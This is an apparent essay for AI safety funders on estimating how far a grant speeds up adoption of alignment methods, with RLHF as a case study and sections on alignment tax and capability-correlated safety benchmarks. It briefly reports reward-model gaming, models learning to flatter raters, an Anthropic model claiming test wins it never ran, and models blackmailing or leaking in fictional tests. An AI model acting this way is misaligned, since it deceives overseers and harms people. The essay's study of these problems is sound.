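Commercial demand changes the calculation, because it puts a limit on how long the wait can last. Suppose that companies will do the work themselves in year T whatever the funder does, and that nobody else is working on it. With the grant, adoption comes when the funded team succeeds or in year T, whichever is earlier. The speedup is then

T − (1 − e^(−bT))/b

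where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. The table shows the result for a team with a rate of 0.25 a year.

| Year in which companies would act | Chance that the funded team succeeds first | Expected speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 92% | 6.3 years |
| 5 | 71% | 2.1 years |
| 2 | 39% | 0.4 years |
| 1 | 22% | 0.1 years |

Moving the company date from year 5 to year 2 cuts the speedup from about 2.1 years to five months, because the team is less likely to finish first and gains less time if it does. The company date also moves closer as an agenda matures, which can be a reason to stop funding it.

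A funder who is unsure of the company date can get a better estimate by calculating the speedup for each plausible date and averaging the results. If year 2 and year 8 are equally likely, this gives an average speedup of 2.5 years, while using the average date, year 5, gives only 2.1. The results differ because year 8 raises the speedup by more than year 2 lowers it.

The grant may also change when a company would do the work itself. A company that sees a charity paying for the work may postpone its own. If it would have acted in year 5 but now waits until year 7, the speedup drops from 2.1 years to 1.7. Early results could instead persuade it to start sooner. *Evolving role of public R&D and public research organizations in innovation*, a survey of economic studies, reports that public research has this effect across whole economies, but that is weak evidence of how one grant would affect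 the plans of three or four AI companies.

### From years gained to value per dollar

The funder can estimate the value of the speedup by multiplying the years gained by the value of a year of use. The grant may also improve the method or spread it to more companies, and it may do harm by helping companies build more capable models sooner.

Value per dollar = (S × B + Q − H) / C

S is the speedup in years, B the benefit per year of use, Q the value of any change in quality or reach, H the harm from faster capabilities, and C the cost of the grant.

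In an invented case, again with a monitor for coding agents, a foundation spends $5 million over five years on a team that would bring about adoption at a rate of 0.25 per year. Other researchers would do so at a rate of 0.1, and companies would build a monitor in year 5 in any event. The average wait for adoption is (1 − e^(−rT))/r, where r is the total rate and T is 5 years. That is 3.93 years without the grant (r = 0.1) and 2.36 years with it (r = 0.35), so the speedup is 1.57 years.

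The monitor prevents $10 million of harm a year, so the time gained is worth $15.7 million. The outside team's version is also better than the one companies would have built, which adds $2 million. But companies that trust the monitor release more capable agents a month sooner, which does $3 million of harm if a full year of such acceleration does $36 million. The net benefit is $14.7 million, or about $2.90 for each dollar of the grant. The next table shows the effect of halving and doubling one input at a time.

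| Input | Starting value | Value per dollar if halved | Value per dollar if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year in which companies would act | 5 | $0.90 | $6.90 |
| Benefit per year of use | $10M | $1.40 | $6.10 |
| Funded team's rate | 0.25 | $1.70 | $4.50 |
| Other researchers' rate | 0.1 | $3.50 | $2.10 |
| Harm from faster capabilities | $3M | $3.20 | $2.30 |
| Gain in quality or reach | $2M | $2.70 | $3.30 |

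The company date matters most, and halving it is the only change that makes the grant worth less than it cost. The benefit per year matters almost as much. But halving and doubling treats every input as equally uncertain, and the harm from faster capabilities is probably much more uncertain than the rest. If the monitor brought forward more capable agents by six months instead of one, the harm would be $18 million and the grant would do slightly more harm than good. People who agree about every other input can disagree this much about the harm, as they do about RLHF.

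Even funders with far better data get such estimates wrong. GiveWell's webinar *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026) covers a programme that turned out to be roughly twice as cost-effective as expected. In it, GiveWell researcher Alex Cohen called the estimates that staff make at the time of a grant "pretty noisy." An AI safety funder should expect its estimates to be noisier and should report a range.

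### Evidence about what would have happened

The more often researchers independently make the same discovery, the easier it is to replace a funded team. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews attempts to count such cases. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 percent said that someone had beaten them to the result they were working on, which implies a rate of about 2.5 percent over the whole life of a project. Structural biologists deposit their protein models in a confidential database before they publish, which makes duplicates easy to spot, and about 2.9 percent of the proteins had duplicates.

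If the chance that someone else publishes an idea stays at 2 to 3 percent a year, the chance that nobody does so in twenty years is between 54 and 67 percent. But Clancy also found that important problems attract many more teams. He suggests 10 percent a year only as a possibility for important ideas, and at that rate the chance that nobody makes the discovery in twenty years is 12 percent. In the simplest model, a team with a rate of 0.25 a year brings the discovery forward by about 36 years if the rest of the world's rate is 0.025, and by about 7 years if it is 0.1.

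The lower rates are probably too low for alignment research. The counts leave out rivals who give up after reading a published result, and funders mostly pick problems that many people already think are important. The counts also measure discovery, not adoption. In *The Location of Academic Institutions and Knowledge Flow to Industry*, Bikard and Marx used duplicate discoveries to compare what became of the same idea in different places. They found that corporate inventors tend to overlook academic work done far from the centres of commercial research in their field. A grant to a university far from these centres could therefore produce a good method early without bringing adoption forward.

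A more direct method is to compare applicants who barely won a grant with those who barely lost. The two groups should be similar, so any later difference between them is probably due to the money. In *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, Jacob and Lefgren (2011) studied applications to the US National Institutes of Health from 1980 to 2000 and found that a grant worth about $1.7 million led to only one additional publication over five years. Rejected applicants probably found other money. Alignment researchers have fewer other sources of funding, so the same comparison might show a larger effect for them.

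Comparing winners with near misses can also overstate a grant's effect. The Scientist's *Study*, a news report on early-career grants in the Netherlands, describes how winners went on to collect more funding than losers whose applications had scored almost as well, so the gap between the two groups also reflects the later grants. Near misses also provide little information about a funder's best grants, which scored well above the cutoff.

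Comparison groups of this kind exist in AI safety. The Long-Term Future Fund's *The grant decision boundary* gives fictionalised versions of applications that the fund narrowly accepted or rejected, including one for a stipend for independent safety research. Bergal (2023), writing for the fund, reported that it raised its standards at the end of 2022, when money became scarcer, and that 28 percent of its earlier grants that year would not have met the new standard. Someone could compare those grantees with later applicants who had the same ratings but were not funded, though the funding shortage also changed the later applicants' other prospects. The fund does not appear to have published such a comparison.

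The people who adopted a method may know best how they would have managed without it. Mansfield (1991), in *Academic research and industrial innovation*, asked research executives at 76 large American firms about products and processes introduced between 1975and 1985. They estimated that, on average, about 11 percent of new products would have been delayed by at least a year without academic research from the preceding fifteen years. The figure ranged from 27 percent in drugs to 1 percent in oil. The firms put the average delay at nine years or more, partly because their own researchers had little incentive to do that kind of work. Mansfield cut this to eight years to be cautious, and his estimate of the benefits to society changed relatively little even with a delay of three. His later survey of 77 firms, summarised in AcaWiki's *Academic research and industrial innovation*, again put the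 share above 10 percent.

These answers concern a world with no recent academic research, and Mansfield warned that he could not estimate the return on one extra dollar. A funder deciding on one grant needs that marginal return, which may be much smaller. Interviews also reach only adopters, so they miss research that was never adopted. Frontier developers have their own reasons to slant their answers. A company proud of its engineers may insist that it would have built the monitor anyway, while one under criticism may give generous credit to an independent laboratory. Interviewing former engineers separately might reduce this problem, especially if the interviewer asks for a date and what the team had planned, rather than how to divide the credit.

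A funder can also compare an agenda with similar ones that received no grant. A fair match is hard to find because funders choose agendas they expect to succeed, so part of any gap in adoption may reflect the funder's good judgment rather than the grant. The gap also looks bigger if the funded agenda draws researchers away from the others, and smaller if its results help them. For AI control, the lack of company papers up to July 2024 suggests that Redwood was ahead, but this evidence may settle little because a company can work on something without publishing it.

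None of these methods gives a number that a funder can put straight into the formula, so somebody still has to make a judgment. GiveWell's *The fungibility question* (2024) describes how its staff do this for a programme that gives children preventive malaria drugs. They put the chance that one of the two largest malaria funders would step in at 20 percent in Sokoto State, Nigeria, and 65 percent in Togo. They also assume that money displaced from the Global Fund, one of the two, does 14 percent as much good elsewhere. On these figures, a grant keeps about 83 percent of its apparent value in Sokoto and 44 percent in Togo. When a reader asked where the 20 percent came from, a GiveWell employee acknowledged that such figures were subjective guesses, and said that staff had occasionally checked whether programmes they had turned down found money elsewhere. An AI safety funder could easily do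 the same with its rejected applicants.

### Who gets the credit

Suppose two foundations each pay half of the $5 million for the monitor, and the team cannot start without both. Each can truthfully report that the team would not exist without its $2.5 million, and so claim the whole $14.7 million of value, or $5.90 per dollar. Adding the two claims together counts the same value twice.

*The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that each claim is correct on its own and that the mistake is adding them together. Asking what would happen if one foundation withdrew is different from asking what would happen if both did. Commenters worried that funders who each count the whole benefit will choose badly. One gave the example of two donors with $1,000 each, who can either fund a $2,000 project together and produce 15 units of good,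 or fund separate $1,000 projects that produce 10 units each. Each donor can claim 15 units from the joint project but only 10 from a separate one, even though the separate projects produce 20 units in total. Another commenter proposed the Shapley value, a method from game theory that divides credit so that the shares add up to the total.

The essay's author replied that donors who calculated properly would notice when each other's money had a better use, and would coordinate. Dividing credit into shares can also mislead. Someone who can secure a $1 billion benefit by spending $2 should do so, even if a one-billionth share of the credit would be worth only $1. The commenters seem right that funders often skip the full calculation, but doing it is a better remedy than assigning shares. GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018) gives a simple version. If a charity's programme saves 1,000 lives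 but draws in government money that would otherwise have saved 250, the charity should count 750. Similarly, if the second foundation's $2.5 million would have produced $5 million of value elsewhere, the first should subtract that from the $14.7 million, which leaves $3.90 per dollar of its own.

Evaluating parallel projects separately can lead to the opposite error, undervaluing them. *Cooperative or competitive altruism* describes three teams working on the same vaccine, each with an independent 50 percent chance of success. A team makes the difference only if it succeeds and the other two fail, which has a 12.5 percent chance. These chances add up to 37.5 percent across the three teams, but the chance that at least one team succeeds is 87.5 percent. A foundation that funds several monitoring teams as insurance should therefore estimate their value as a group.

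A funder can also overestimate a grant's effect by crediting it with everything the grantee did. If a foundation provides $1 million of the $10 million a laboratory spends each year, the grant pays for whatever the laboratory would otherwise have cut, probably its least promising project. Berger's claim that Redwood would not exist without philanthropy is about all its donors together, so it does not show what Redwood would have done without Coefficient's latest grant. The grantee's staff would also have done something else without the grant. A researcher who spends three years building a monitor at a nonprofit might have built one at a frontier developer, with better access to the models.

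The most serious version of this mistake is counting benefits after the date when companies would have acted anyway. If companies use the monitor in the example for ten years, it prevents $100 million of harm. A foundation that claims the full amount overstates the value of the time it gained by a factor of more than six.

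## Reinforcement learning from human feedback as the test case

RLHF is probably the most widely adopted method to come out of alignment research. Safety researchers worked on it for years before it had much commercial value, so supporters of early funding can claim it as a success. Critics can treat it as a warning, because it may have helped start the commercial race that many safety funders fear. Both claims depend on who paid for the work and when companies would have done it themselves.

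### How the method works

People can often recognise good work more easily than they can define it. Nobody has a formula for a good summary, but most readers can pick the better of two. RLHF uses such choices to train a model.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback to make InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI started with GPT-3, a language model trained to predict the next piece of text on web pages, which often failed to do what users asked. When asked in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, GPT-3 replied with more story prompts.

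About 40 contractors first wrote good answers to sample requests, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same request, and a separate reward model learned to predict their preferences. Finally, the team trained the language model to write answers that the reward model would score highly. Because the reward model does the scoring, this last step can use far more answers than people could read.

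The reward model gives each answer a score, r, and the scores imply how often people should prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Two answers with equal scores should each win half the time, and an answer that scores one point higher should win about 73 percent of the time. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the contractors' choices as well as possible. Elo ratings in chess work similarly.

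The reward model only approximates what people want, and a model that trains against it for long enough will find its mistakes. Christiano has told of an OpenAI model, trained to write positive text, that steered whatever it was given towards a wedding party. To limit this, Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty for straying too far from the supervised model:

Objective = average of [ r(y) − β × log( p(y) / p₀(y) ) ]

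Here y is an answer, p(y) is the probability that the model now gives it, p₀(y) is the probability that the supervised model gave it, and β sets the size of the penalty.

### From backflips to ChatGPT

Academics had trained machines on human ratings for years before OpenAI and DeepMind took up the idea. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) acknowledged in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as two earlier papers by Riad Akrour and others, which dealt with much simpler tasks. They made the approach work with large neural networks at a reasonable price. They showed people pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 of these comparisons, which took less than an hour. For an Atari game, they estimated that about 5,000 comparisons would cost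 $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, and that computing would cost $25.

The low price mattered because few people expected it. Christiano recalled in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that most machine learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought training AI on expensive human judgments was impractical. He planned to apply the method to language models by the first half of 2018, and later judged that schedule about 2.5 times too optimistic. His first attempt, with an older type of language model, did not look promising enough to scale up. Irving, who also joined OpenAI in 2017, then built a larger team for this work.

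The team's first results were mixed. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), raters preferred the model's summaries to ones written by people, but not to a copy of the article's first three sentences. A year later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues reported in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) that their models' summaries of Reddit posts clearly beat both those written by people and those from much larger models trained only with supervised learning.

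InstructGPT extended the method to the ordinary requests of OpenAI's customers. Raters preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Reinforcement learning for the largest version took less than 2 percent of the computing used to train GPT-3. OpenAI had adopted RLHF by 2022, less than five years after the backflip paper, and ChatGPT followed that November. Training on preferences has since become a standard step in making a chat model, although AI systems now supply many of the judgments.

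### Who paid for it

OpenAI was a nonprofit in 2017, so donors presumably paid for its part in the early work. The nonprofit received less than $45 million from Elon Musk and more than $90 million from others, according to OpenAI (2024). Musk later sued. *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* (Legum, 2026) quotes his testimony that OpenAI had used "$38 million of essentially free funding" to create a for-profit company. A federal jury found in May 2026 that he had sued too late, so it never ruled on whether OpenAI had misused the donations, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*.

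OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary in 2019, so it could already raise money from investors when it did the work on summaries, InstructGPT and ChatGPT. Donors supported RLHF research while it was far from any product, and the research then moved towards commercial funding along with the rest of the organisation. This kind of handoff is unusual and would be hard for a funder to plan.

DeepMind's involvement weakens the view that only charity would pay for research at this stage. Three of the 2017 paper's six authors worked there, and Google had owned DeepMind since 2014, so a company was already paying for RLHF when its most impressive result was a simulated robot doing backflips.

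The charitable grant closest to the method came earlier and was much smaller. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, awarded $6.5 million to 37 researchers (*2015 AI Safety Grant Program*). Christiano, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, received $50,000 to study how a system could act as a human overseer would want without the overseer checking every decision. In an interview, *AI Researcher Paul Christiano* (Kumar, 2016), he proposed that people review only the decisions from which the machine would learn most. The 2017 paper used a version of this idea, choosing clips on which several reward models disagreed, though this method made the results worse on some tasks.

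Even this link is weak, because Christiano had begun writing about the approach in 2015 and might well have pursued it without the $50,000. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) acknowledges support from OpenAI and DeepMind but does not mention the institute.

Open Philanthropy had put $1,186,000 into the same programme, alongside Musk's money. In its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), staff estimated that about eight of the 37 projects would have fallen below the funding bar without its contribution. But the programme would have gone ahead anyway, and they thought their money had probably made a relatively small difference to its wider benefits. They had also become more worried about applicants who describe their existing research as safety work and then carry on as before, so that the grant pays for work they would have done anyway.

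### What the $30 million was for

Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI was far larger, at $10 million a year for three years, or roughly a fifth of everything the nonprofit raised. Although the first RLHF paper appeared only three months after the announcement, Open Philanthropy had other aims for the grant. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed a partnership. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work.

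Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that the case for the grant depended on this partnership, particularly the chance to influence how OpenAI approached safety. It expected to achieve more by working closely with OpenAI than by "supporting any particular line of research". The grant was for general support, when most of OpenAI's work aimed to advance AI as a whole.

It is therefore doubtful that this grant was responsible for RLHF. The work behind the first paper was probably well under way by March 2017, and DeepMind was paying for part of it. There is no evidence that OpenAI would have cut the project without the grant. Christiano's history of the work describes how Amodei persuaded him to use real human feedback right away and how Irving pushed for language models, but it does not mention the grant.

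The partnership could still have helped later. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to encourage alignment research that he found promising, which may have made it easier for Irving's team to grow in 2018. Even that would be hard to attribute to the board seat, because he could have encouraged Amodei and Christiano without the grant. Open Philanthropy disclosed that both men were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister.

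Karnofsky later told an interviewer that much of the grant's purpose had been to take part in OpenAI's early decisions, and that it was highly debatable whether OpenAI had been bad for the world. A fair judgment of the grant has to start with what the board seat changed at OpenAI, which is a separate question from whether RLHF was good.

### The argument over ChatGPT

Christiano published his defence of RLHF in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out. He argued that researchers have to solve basic alignment problems before they can work productively on harder ones, partly because methods such as debate use the same technical ingredients. He also thought that others would have built RLHF once it mattered commercially, and that simpler training on good examples worked nearly as well. He argued that holding RLHF back would have hidden how capable the models already were and made later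 progress more abrupt. In a footnote added much later, he guessed that all his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

A critic Christiano calls Oliver replied in the comments that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and attributed most of that effect to RLHF. Oliver had been arguing for two years that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling language models. He recalled, while admitting he might be misremembering, that Christiano had doubted this because more companies would already be working on it if the commercial gains were so large.

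Oliver also pointed out that people who worked on RLHF used to say that nobody else would do it. Christiano replied that he had always expected somebody to do it eventually, and that the value lay in starting the next stage of research sooner. In terms of the speedup formula, he was claiming that companies would have adopted RLHF fairly soon anyway. If he was right, the early work deserves less blame for ChatGPT and less credit for the head start.

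He can avoid this problem if the benefits came first. Alignment researchers could study RLHF from 2017, but it had little commercial value until models like GPT-3 appeared in 2020. An early start could have given them three useful years while bringing products forward by much less than that.

Oliver and Christiano came closer to agreeing on how much investment ChatGPT had added. Oliver guessed that total AI investment in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, and Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have added $10 billion to a total of that size, or 2 to 5 percent. Another commenter thought Oliver's total was much too high and guessed about $50 billion for the major companies. Oliver and Christiano still disagreed on how far ChatGPT's release had brought forward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

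| | Christiano | Oliver |
|---|---|---|
| Extra AI investment due to ChatGPT | Accepts 2 to 5% | $10 billion, or 2 to 5% |
| Effect of that money on AGI, compared with other AI spending | No adjustment | 3 to 5 times as great |
| Chance that ChatGPT transformed the race between companies | Gives it little weight | Small, but with a very large effect |
| Time by which ChatGPT brought AGI forward | 1 to 4 weeks | 8 to 16 weeks |
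| Share of ChatGPT's effect due to RLHF | Small | At least half |

Most of the gap comes from Oliver's multiplier of 3 to 5. Christiano thought that 2 to 5 percent more investment might bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, and the multiplier raises that to between 3 and 10 weeks. Oliver chose it because he expected the new money to go more directly towards AGI than most AI spending, but he called it a guess. His worry about a race between Google and Microsoft accounts for the rest of the gap.

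But both ranges measure the effect of ChatGPT, and a funder judging RLHF needs to know the effect of RLHF itself. Oliver's figures imply that this was at least 4 to 8 weeks. Christiano expected that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if it had been trained with supervised learning on good conversations, which fits his guess that all his own work had an effect of a few days. Their estimates therefore differ by perhaps a factor of ten for RLHF, compared with about five for ChatGPT.

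### What later evidence settles

Christiano's claim that supervised training works nearly as well is the easiest to test, and the InstructGPT results count against it. Raters preferred the largest RLHF model to a model of the same size with supervised training alone 73 percent of the time. But the RLHF model had also learned from the rankings, so the comparison does not show how well the supervised model would have done if OpenAI had put the same effort into more written examples.

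Christiano relied instead on a comparison of two later OpenAI models. Text-davinci-002 was trained to imitate the answers that reviewers rated highest, while text-davinci-003 had full RLHF. He had seen tests that showed a real but modest difference between them. But text-davinci-002 had already learned a good deal from human ratings, and some commenters counted its training as a form of reinforcement learning. The comparison therefore understates how much human feedback contributed overall.

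Oliver thought Microsoft's Bing chatbot was better evidence. The chatbot, which called itself Sydney, became notorious in February 2023 for hostile replies. The writer Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and on that assumption Oliver called it "economically unviable". Another commenter thought Microsoft had just trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not. Oliver offered to bet that more supervised training would not fix it. Nobody can conclude much from the chatbot's failure without knowing how Microsoft trained it, but the episode does support one commenter's suggestion that RLHF helps more with preventing terrible answers than with producing good ones, and a large company may care more about preventing terrible ones.

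Oliver raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half when an analyst reported that its user base was growing faster than any before it. That growth supports his view of ChatGPT's impact but doesn't show how much of the impact was due to RLHF. Christiano and another commenter gave much of the credit to a free, simple chat window that let the public see what language models could already do.

The commercial success since then also supports both sides. Daily Sabah described OpenAI as an $850 billion company in May 2026, so Oliver was right that chat products were worth a great deal. But the more they were worth, the sooner some competitor would have pursued them, which is Christiano's point about replacement. Oliver asked for an example of an RLHF team with no connection to Christiano's group, and DeepMind would not qualify, since it helped write the 2017 paper and later hired Irving. The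 earlier academic papers are better evidence that someone else would have developed the method, although they had not shown it working at scale.

On balance, Oliver seems to have been closer to right about RLHF's commercial value, and Christiano about how likely others were to have developed it within a few years. Nothing since 2023 has tested the multiplier, because a test would require knowing when AGI would have arrived without ChatGPT.

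### The head start that came too early

Christiano conceded one argument against his own work. He had hoped RLHF would quickly lead to debate and to methods that break a hard question into easier ones, and he expected these to show interesting results on models about the size of Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3. He wrote that he was "off by about 2 orders of magnitude". *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) estimates Curie at 6.7 billion parameters. If he meant parameters, the methods needed models with around 670 billion, nearly four times as many as the largest GPT-3.

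Most of the work meant to follow RLHF did poorly on GPT-3 and seemed to start working only on later models. Christiano admitted that researchers could therefore have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on approaches that suited smaller models. This weakens the argument that the benefits came before the harms, because the three years that RLHF gained were worth less if the follow-up research had to wait for larger models anyway. Debate, the agenda he most hoped to reach, still isn't in regular use at any frontier developer.

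A funder that backed RLHF in 2017 only as a step toward debate would have been right about its adoption but wrong about why adoption was desirable. A grant proposal that relies on a second method should include a separate forecast for that method, with the size of model it needs and the year such models are likely to exist.

### What RLHF does for alignment

RLHF clearly makes models do more of what their users ask. On tasks where the answer should come only from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time, against 41 percent for GPT-3. It also produced about a quarter fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when told to be respectful. The model lost little ability on standard tests once Ouyang and colleagues mixed some ordinary text prediction into the training. They argued that companies might not adopt an alignment method that made models noticeably worse.

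InstructGPT's tendency to follow instructions could also do harm. When told to be toxic, it was much more toxic than GPT-3, and Ouyang and colleagues thought that following harmful instructions was perhaps its greatest limitation. RLHF also aligns a model with the preferences of particular people. The contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, agreed with each other only about 73 percent of the time, and followed instructions written by OpenAI's researchers. They were told to reward modesty about one's knowledge, which may be why the model hedged on questions with clear answers.

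A deeper problem is that raters can reward only what they can see and understand. They may approve answers that look right but are wrong, and a model trained on their approval can learn to flatter or mislead them. Christiano accepted from the start that RLHF might fail on more capable systems, because people would struggle to judge their work and the systems might behave well until they could cause harm too quickly for anyone to stop them. He defended RLHF as a first step but warned against treating progress on it as progress on alignment.

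Funders and developers now seem to act on a similar view, since they back AI control and interpretability alongside RLHF. For example, when an Anthropic model claimed to have won test runs it had never carried out, a rater who saw only the claim would have had little reason to mark it down.

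## Telling early-stage funding from paying for a company's product research

RLHF spread because it made chat models more useful, and critics see a general objection in cases like it. If a safety method will improve a product, the company selling it has a reason to develop the method, so a grant for the work is likely to subsidize the product. The grant may also do harm. *When is AI safety research harmful* describes how safety research makes AI systems do what people want, which leads companies to deploy them more widely. Wider deployment could be harmful if safety is very hard to achieve, because a system that seems safe enough to deploy probably isn't.

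The best reply is Nelson and Arrow's argument that firms spend too little on research their competitors can also use, which can hold even for research that improves products. A maker of plant-based meat improves the taste until more research would no longer pay for itself, while a charity that wants fewer animals in factory farms would like it to go further. Likewise, a developer will make its coding agents only as honest as its customers demand.

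The reply fails when one company would gain enough to fund the work alone. In the earlier example, none of the five developers would pay $10 million for a method that might bring it $20 million, but a developer that stood to gain more than about $64 million would pay for the whole project. Companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars may well expect that much from a method that noticeably improves their main product. The reply also fails when a company can keep the result secret, or when the work is useful only for that company's models.

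The reply also doesn't address the worry about speed, because a result that every developer can use may help them all sell more and build faster.

### The negative alignment tax

An alignment tax is what a developer gives up by building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. LessWrong's *alignment tax*, a reference page on a forum where many alignment researchers post, counts money, developer time, computing power and lost performance. If there is no tax, a company has no reason to deploy the unaligned version. At the other extreme, aligning the system eliminates all of its performance. Some researchers now argue that the tax can be negative, meaning that alignment work adds more to a product's value than it costs.

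*The case for a negative alignment tax* reports a survey of more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers. About 70 percent disagreed that researchers should avoid alignment work that has some chance of advancing capabilities, and about 65 percent disagreed that alignment and capabilities are mutually exclusive goals. Grantees have an interest in that opinion, as does AE Studio, a technology company that does alignment research. AE Studio's *Alignment can be the "Military-Grade Engineering" of AI* compares alignment to the F-16 fighter, noting that military leaders at first dismissed the plane's advocates as naive.

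Examples of alignment research with commercial value are easy to find. In *ceselder's shortform*, one participant pointed out that no company wants a product that leaks personal information or writes expected test results into its code, and thought alignment was probably the biggest obstacle to selling agents that use tools. Another replied that this was only partly true, because interpretability and work on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, were unlikely to make AI more profitable. Google DeepMind's probes, which take little compute to run, are a counterexample for interpretability, but the reply still seems right about work on scheming.

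Supporters and critics of subsidies can both cite the negative tax. Supporters can say that a grant has a good chance of succeeding because companies will readily adopt a method that improves their products. Critics can say that companies with so much to gain would have paid for the research themselves. But the tax is what a company loses or gains by using a method that already exists, while the critics' objection is about who pays to discover it. A company may readily adopt a method whose discovery it would never have funded, especially if nobody knew beforehand that the method would be profitable. A grant can achieve the most in that situation, and less once the commercial gain is obvious.

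Parts of one technique can also have different alignment taxes. A commenter on *The case for a negative alignment tax* described an agent that predicts the consequences of an action before taking it. It can check whether the action will work, what it will cost and whether it is ethical, but the ethical check makes the agent slightly slower. A company interested only in performance would build the predictor and leave out the ethical check, so a charity should fund that check.

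Even if alignment work makes AI systems more useful on average (a negative alignment tax), the first dangerous system powerful enough to transform society could still be easier to build than the first safe one. A critic of the post made this point in *Here are some different things you might have clustered as “alignment tax”*.

### How far safety benchmarks measure general ability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) describes researchers who present work on general capabilities as safety work to appeal to grantmakers. Open Philanthropy had feared something similar in 2017. The paper also uses "safetywashing" for companies that advertise gains in capability as gains in safety. To find out how easily existing benchmarks allow this, Ren, Basart and colleagues measured whether models that do well on safety benchmarks are simply the more capable ones.

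They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning. They used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to find the weighted combination of the tests on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in scores, and they used each model's value on it as its capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, always counting safer as higher, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100 percent means the rankings are identical, zero means they are unrelated, and −100 percent means one is the reverse of the other.

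| What a model has to do to score well | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Answer questions on long passages (for research on scalable oversight) | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Recognise everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoid common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Give answers that people would prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Treat people of different groups alike in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
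| Resist jailbreaks that another AI system writes | TAP | −42.8% |
| Avoid repeating the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lack knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

The capability tests correlated with each other at 67.5 percent on average, so a safety benchmark that correlates with them about as strongly adds little to what they already measure. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general ability. For the benchmarks at the top of the table, a model's training compute predicted its safety score about as well as its capability did.

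The Brier score, which funders use to grade their forecasts, can mix progress on alignment with general improvements to a company's product. When applied to a model's answers, it combines the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy with a second term that shrinks as the model gets more answers right. Across chat models, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 95.5 percent, while a measure of the confidence gap alone correlated at only 20.1 percent. A grantee could therefore report a better Brier score just by switching to a more accurate model.

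The study left out areas without established benchmarks, such as transparency, so it provides no evidence about most interpretability research. It also compared finished models with one another, so it does not rule out that a technique could make a given model more truthful, even though larger models are more truthful without it. Researchers can allow for this by testing a technique on a single model, but Ren and colleagues found that researchers easily ignore such norms in later work. The correlations can also change. A companion post, *the bitter lesson for ai safety research*, notes that truthfulness seemed less tied to capability in weaker models and predicts that sycophancy will follow the same course.

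Later work supports the warning but suggests that the overlap varies between benchmarks. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability than with other benchmarks for the same concept. The exceptions were benchmarks for refusing harmful requests and avoiding needless refusals, where models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. Accuracy on BBQ, a bias test, correlated more strongly with reasoning than with other measures of bias, yet it is often the only bias result that companies report for new models.

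Tests of models acting as agents gave different results. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 10 percent between safety and a popular measure of general quality. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), which ranked 18 models, suggested that improving reasoning alone may even erode safety. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared models' factual knowledge scores with their behavior as agents. Knowledge had a 60 percent correlation with success at ordinary tasks, but only 8 percent with resisting jailbreaks. More knowledgeable models were also more likely to blackmail or leak information in fictional scenarios. The correlation between knowledge and safe behavior in those scenarios was −44 percent across 21 models, but weakened to −16 percent across 40.

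Small samples are a serious problem in this work. Wang and colleagues at first saw a strong trade-off between two safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −64 percent across seven models, but the correlation was 2 percent across eighteen models.

If a safety score rises with general ability, the problem it measures will probably shrink as companies improve their models, whoever pays for the research. If the correlation is low, the problem may persist, but companies may still work on it. Jailbreak resistance had a low correlation with general ability in 2024, yet Google DeepMind paid for its own defences because misuse of Gemini could harm the company.

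### Questions for a grant officer

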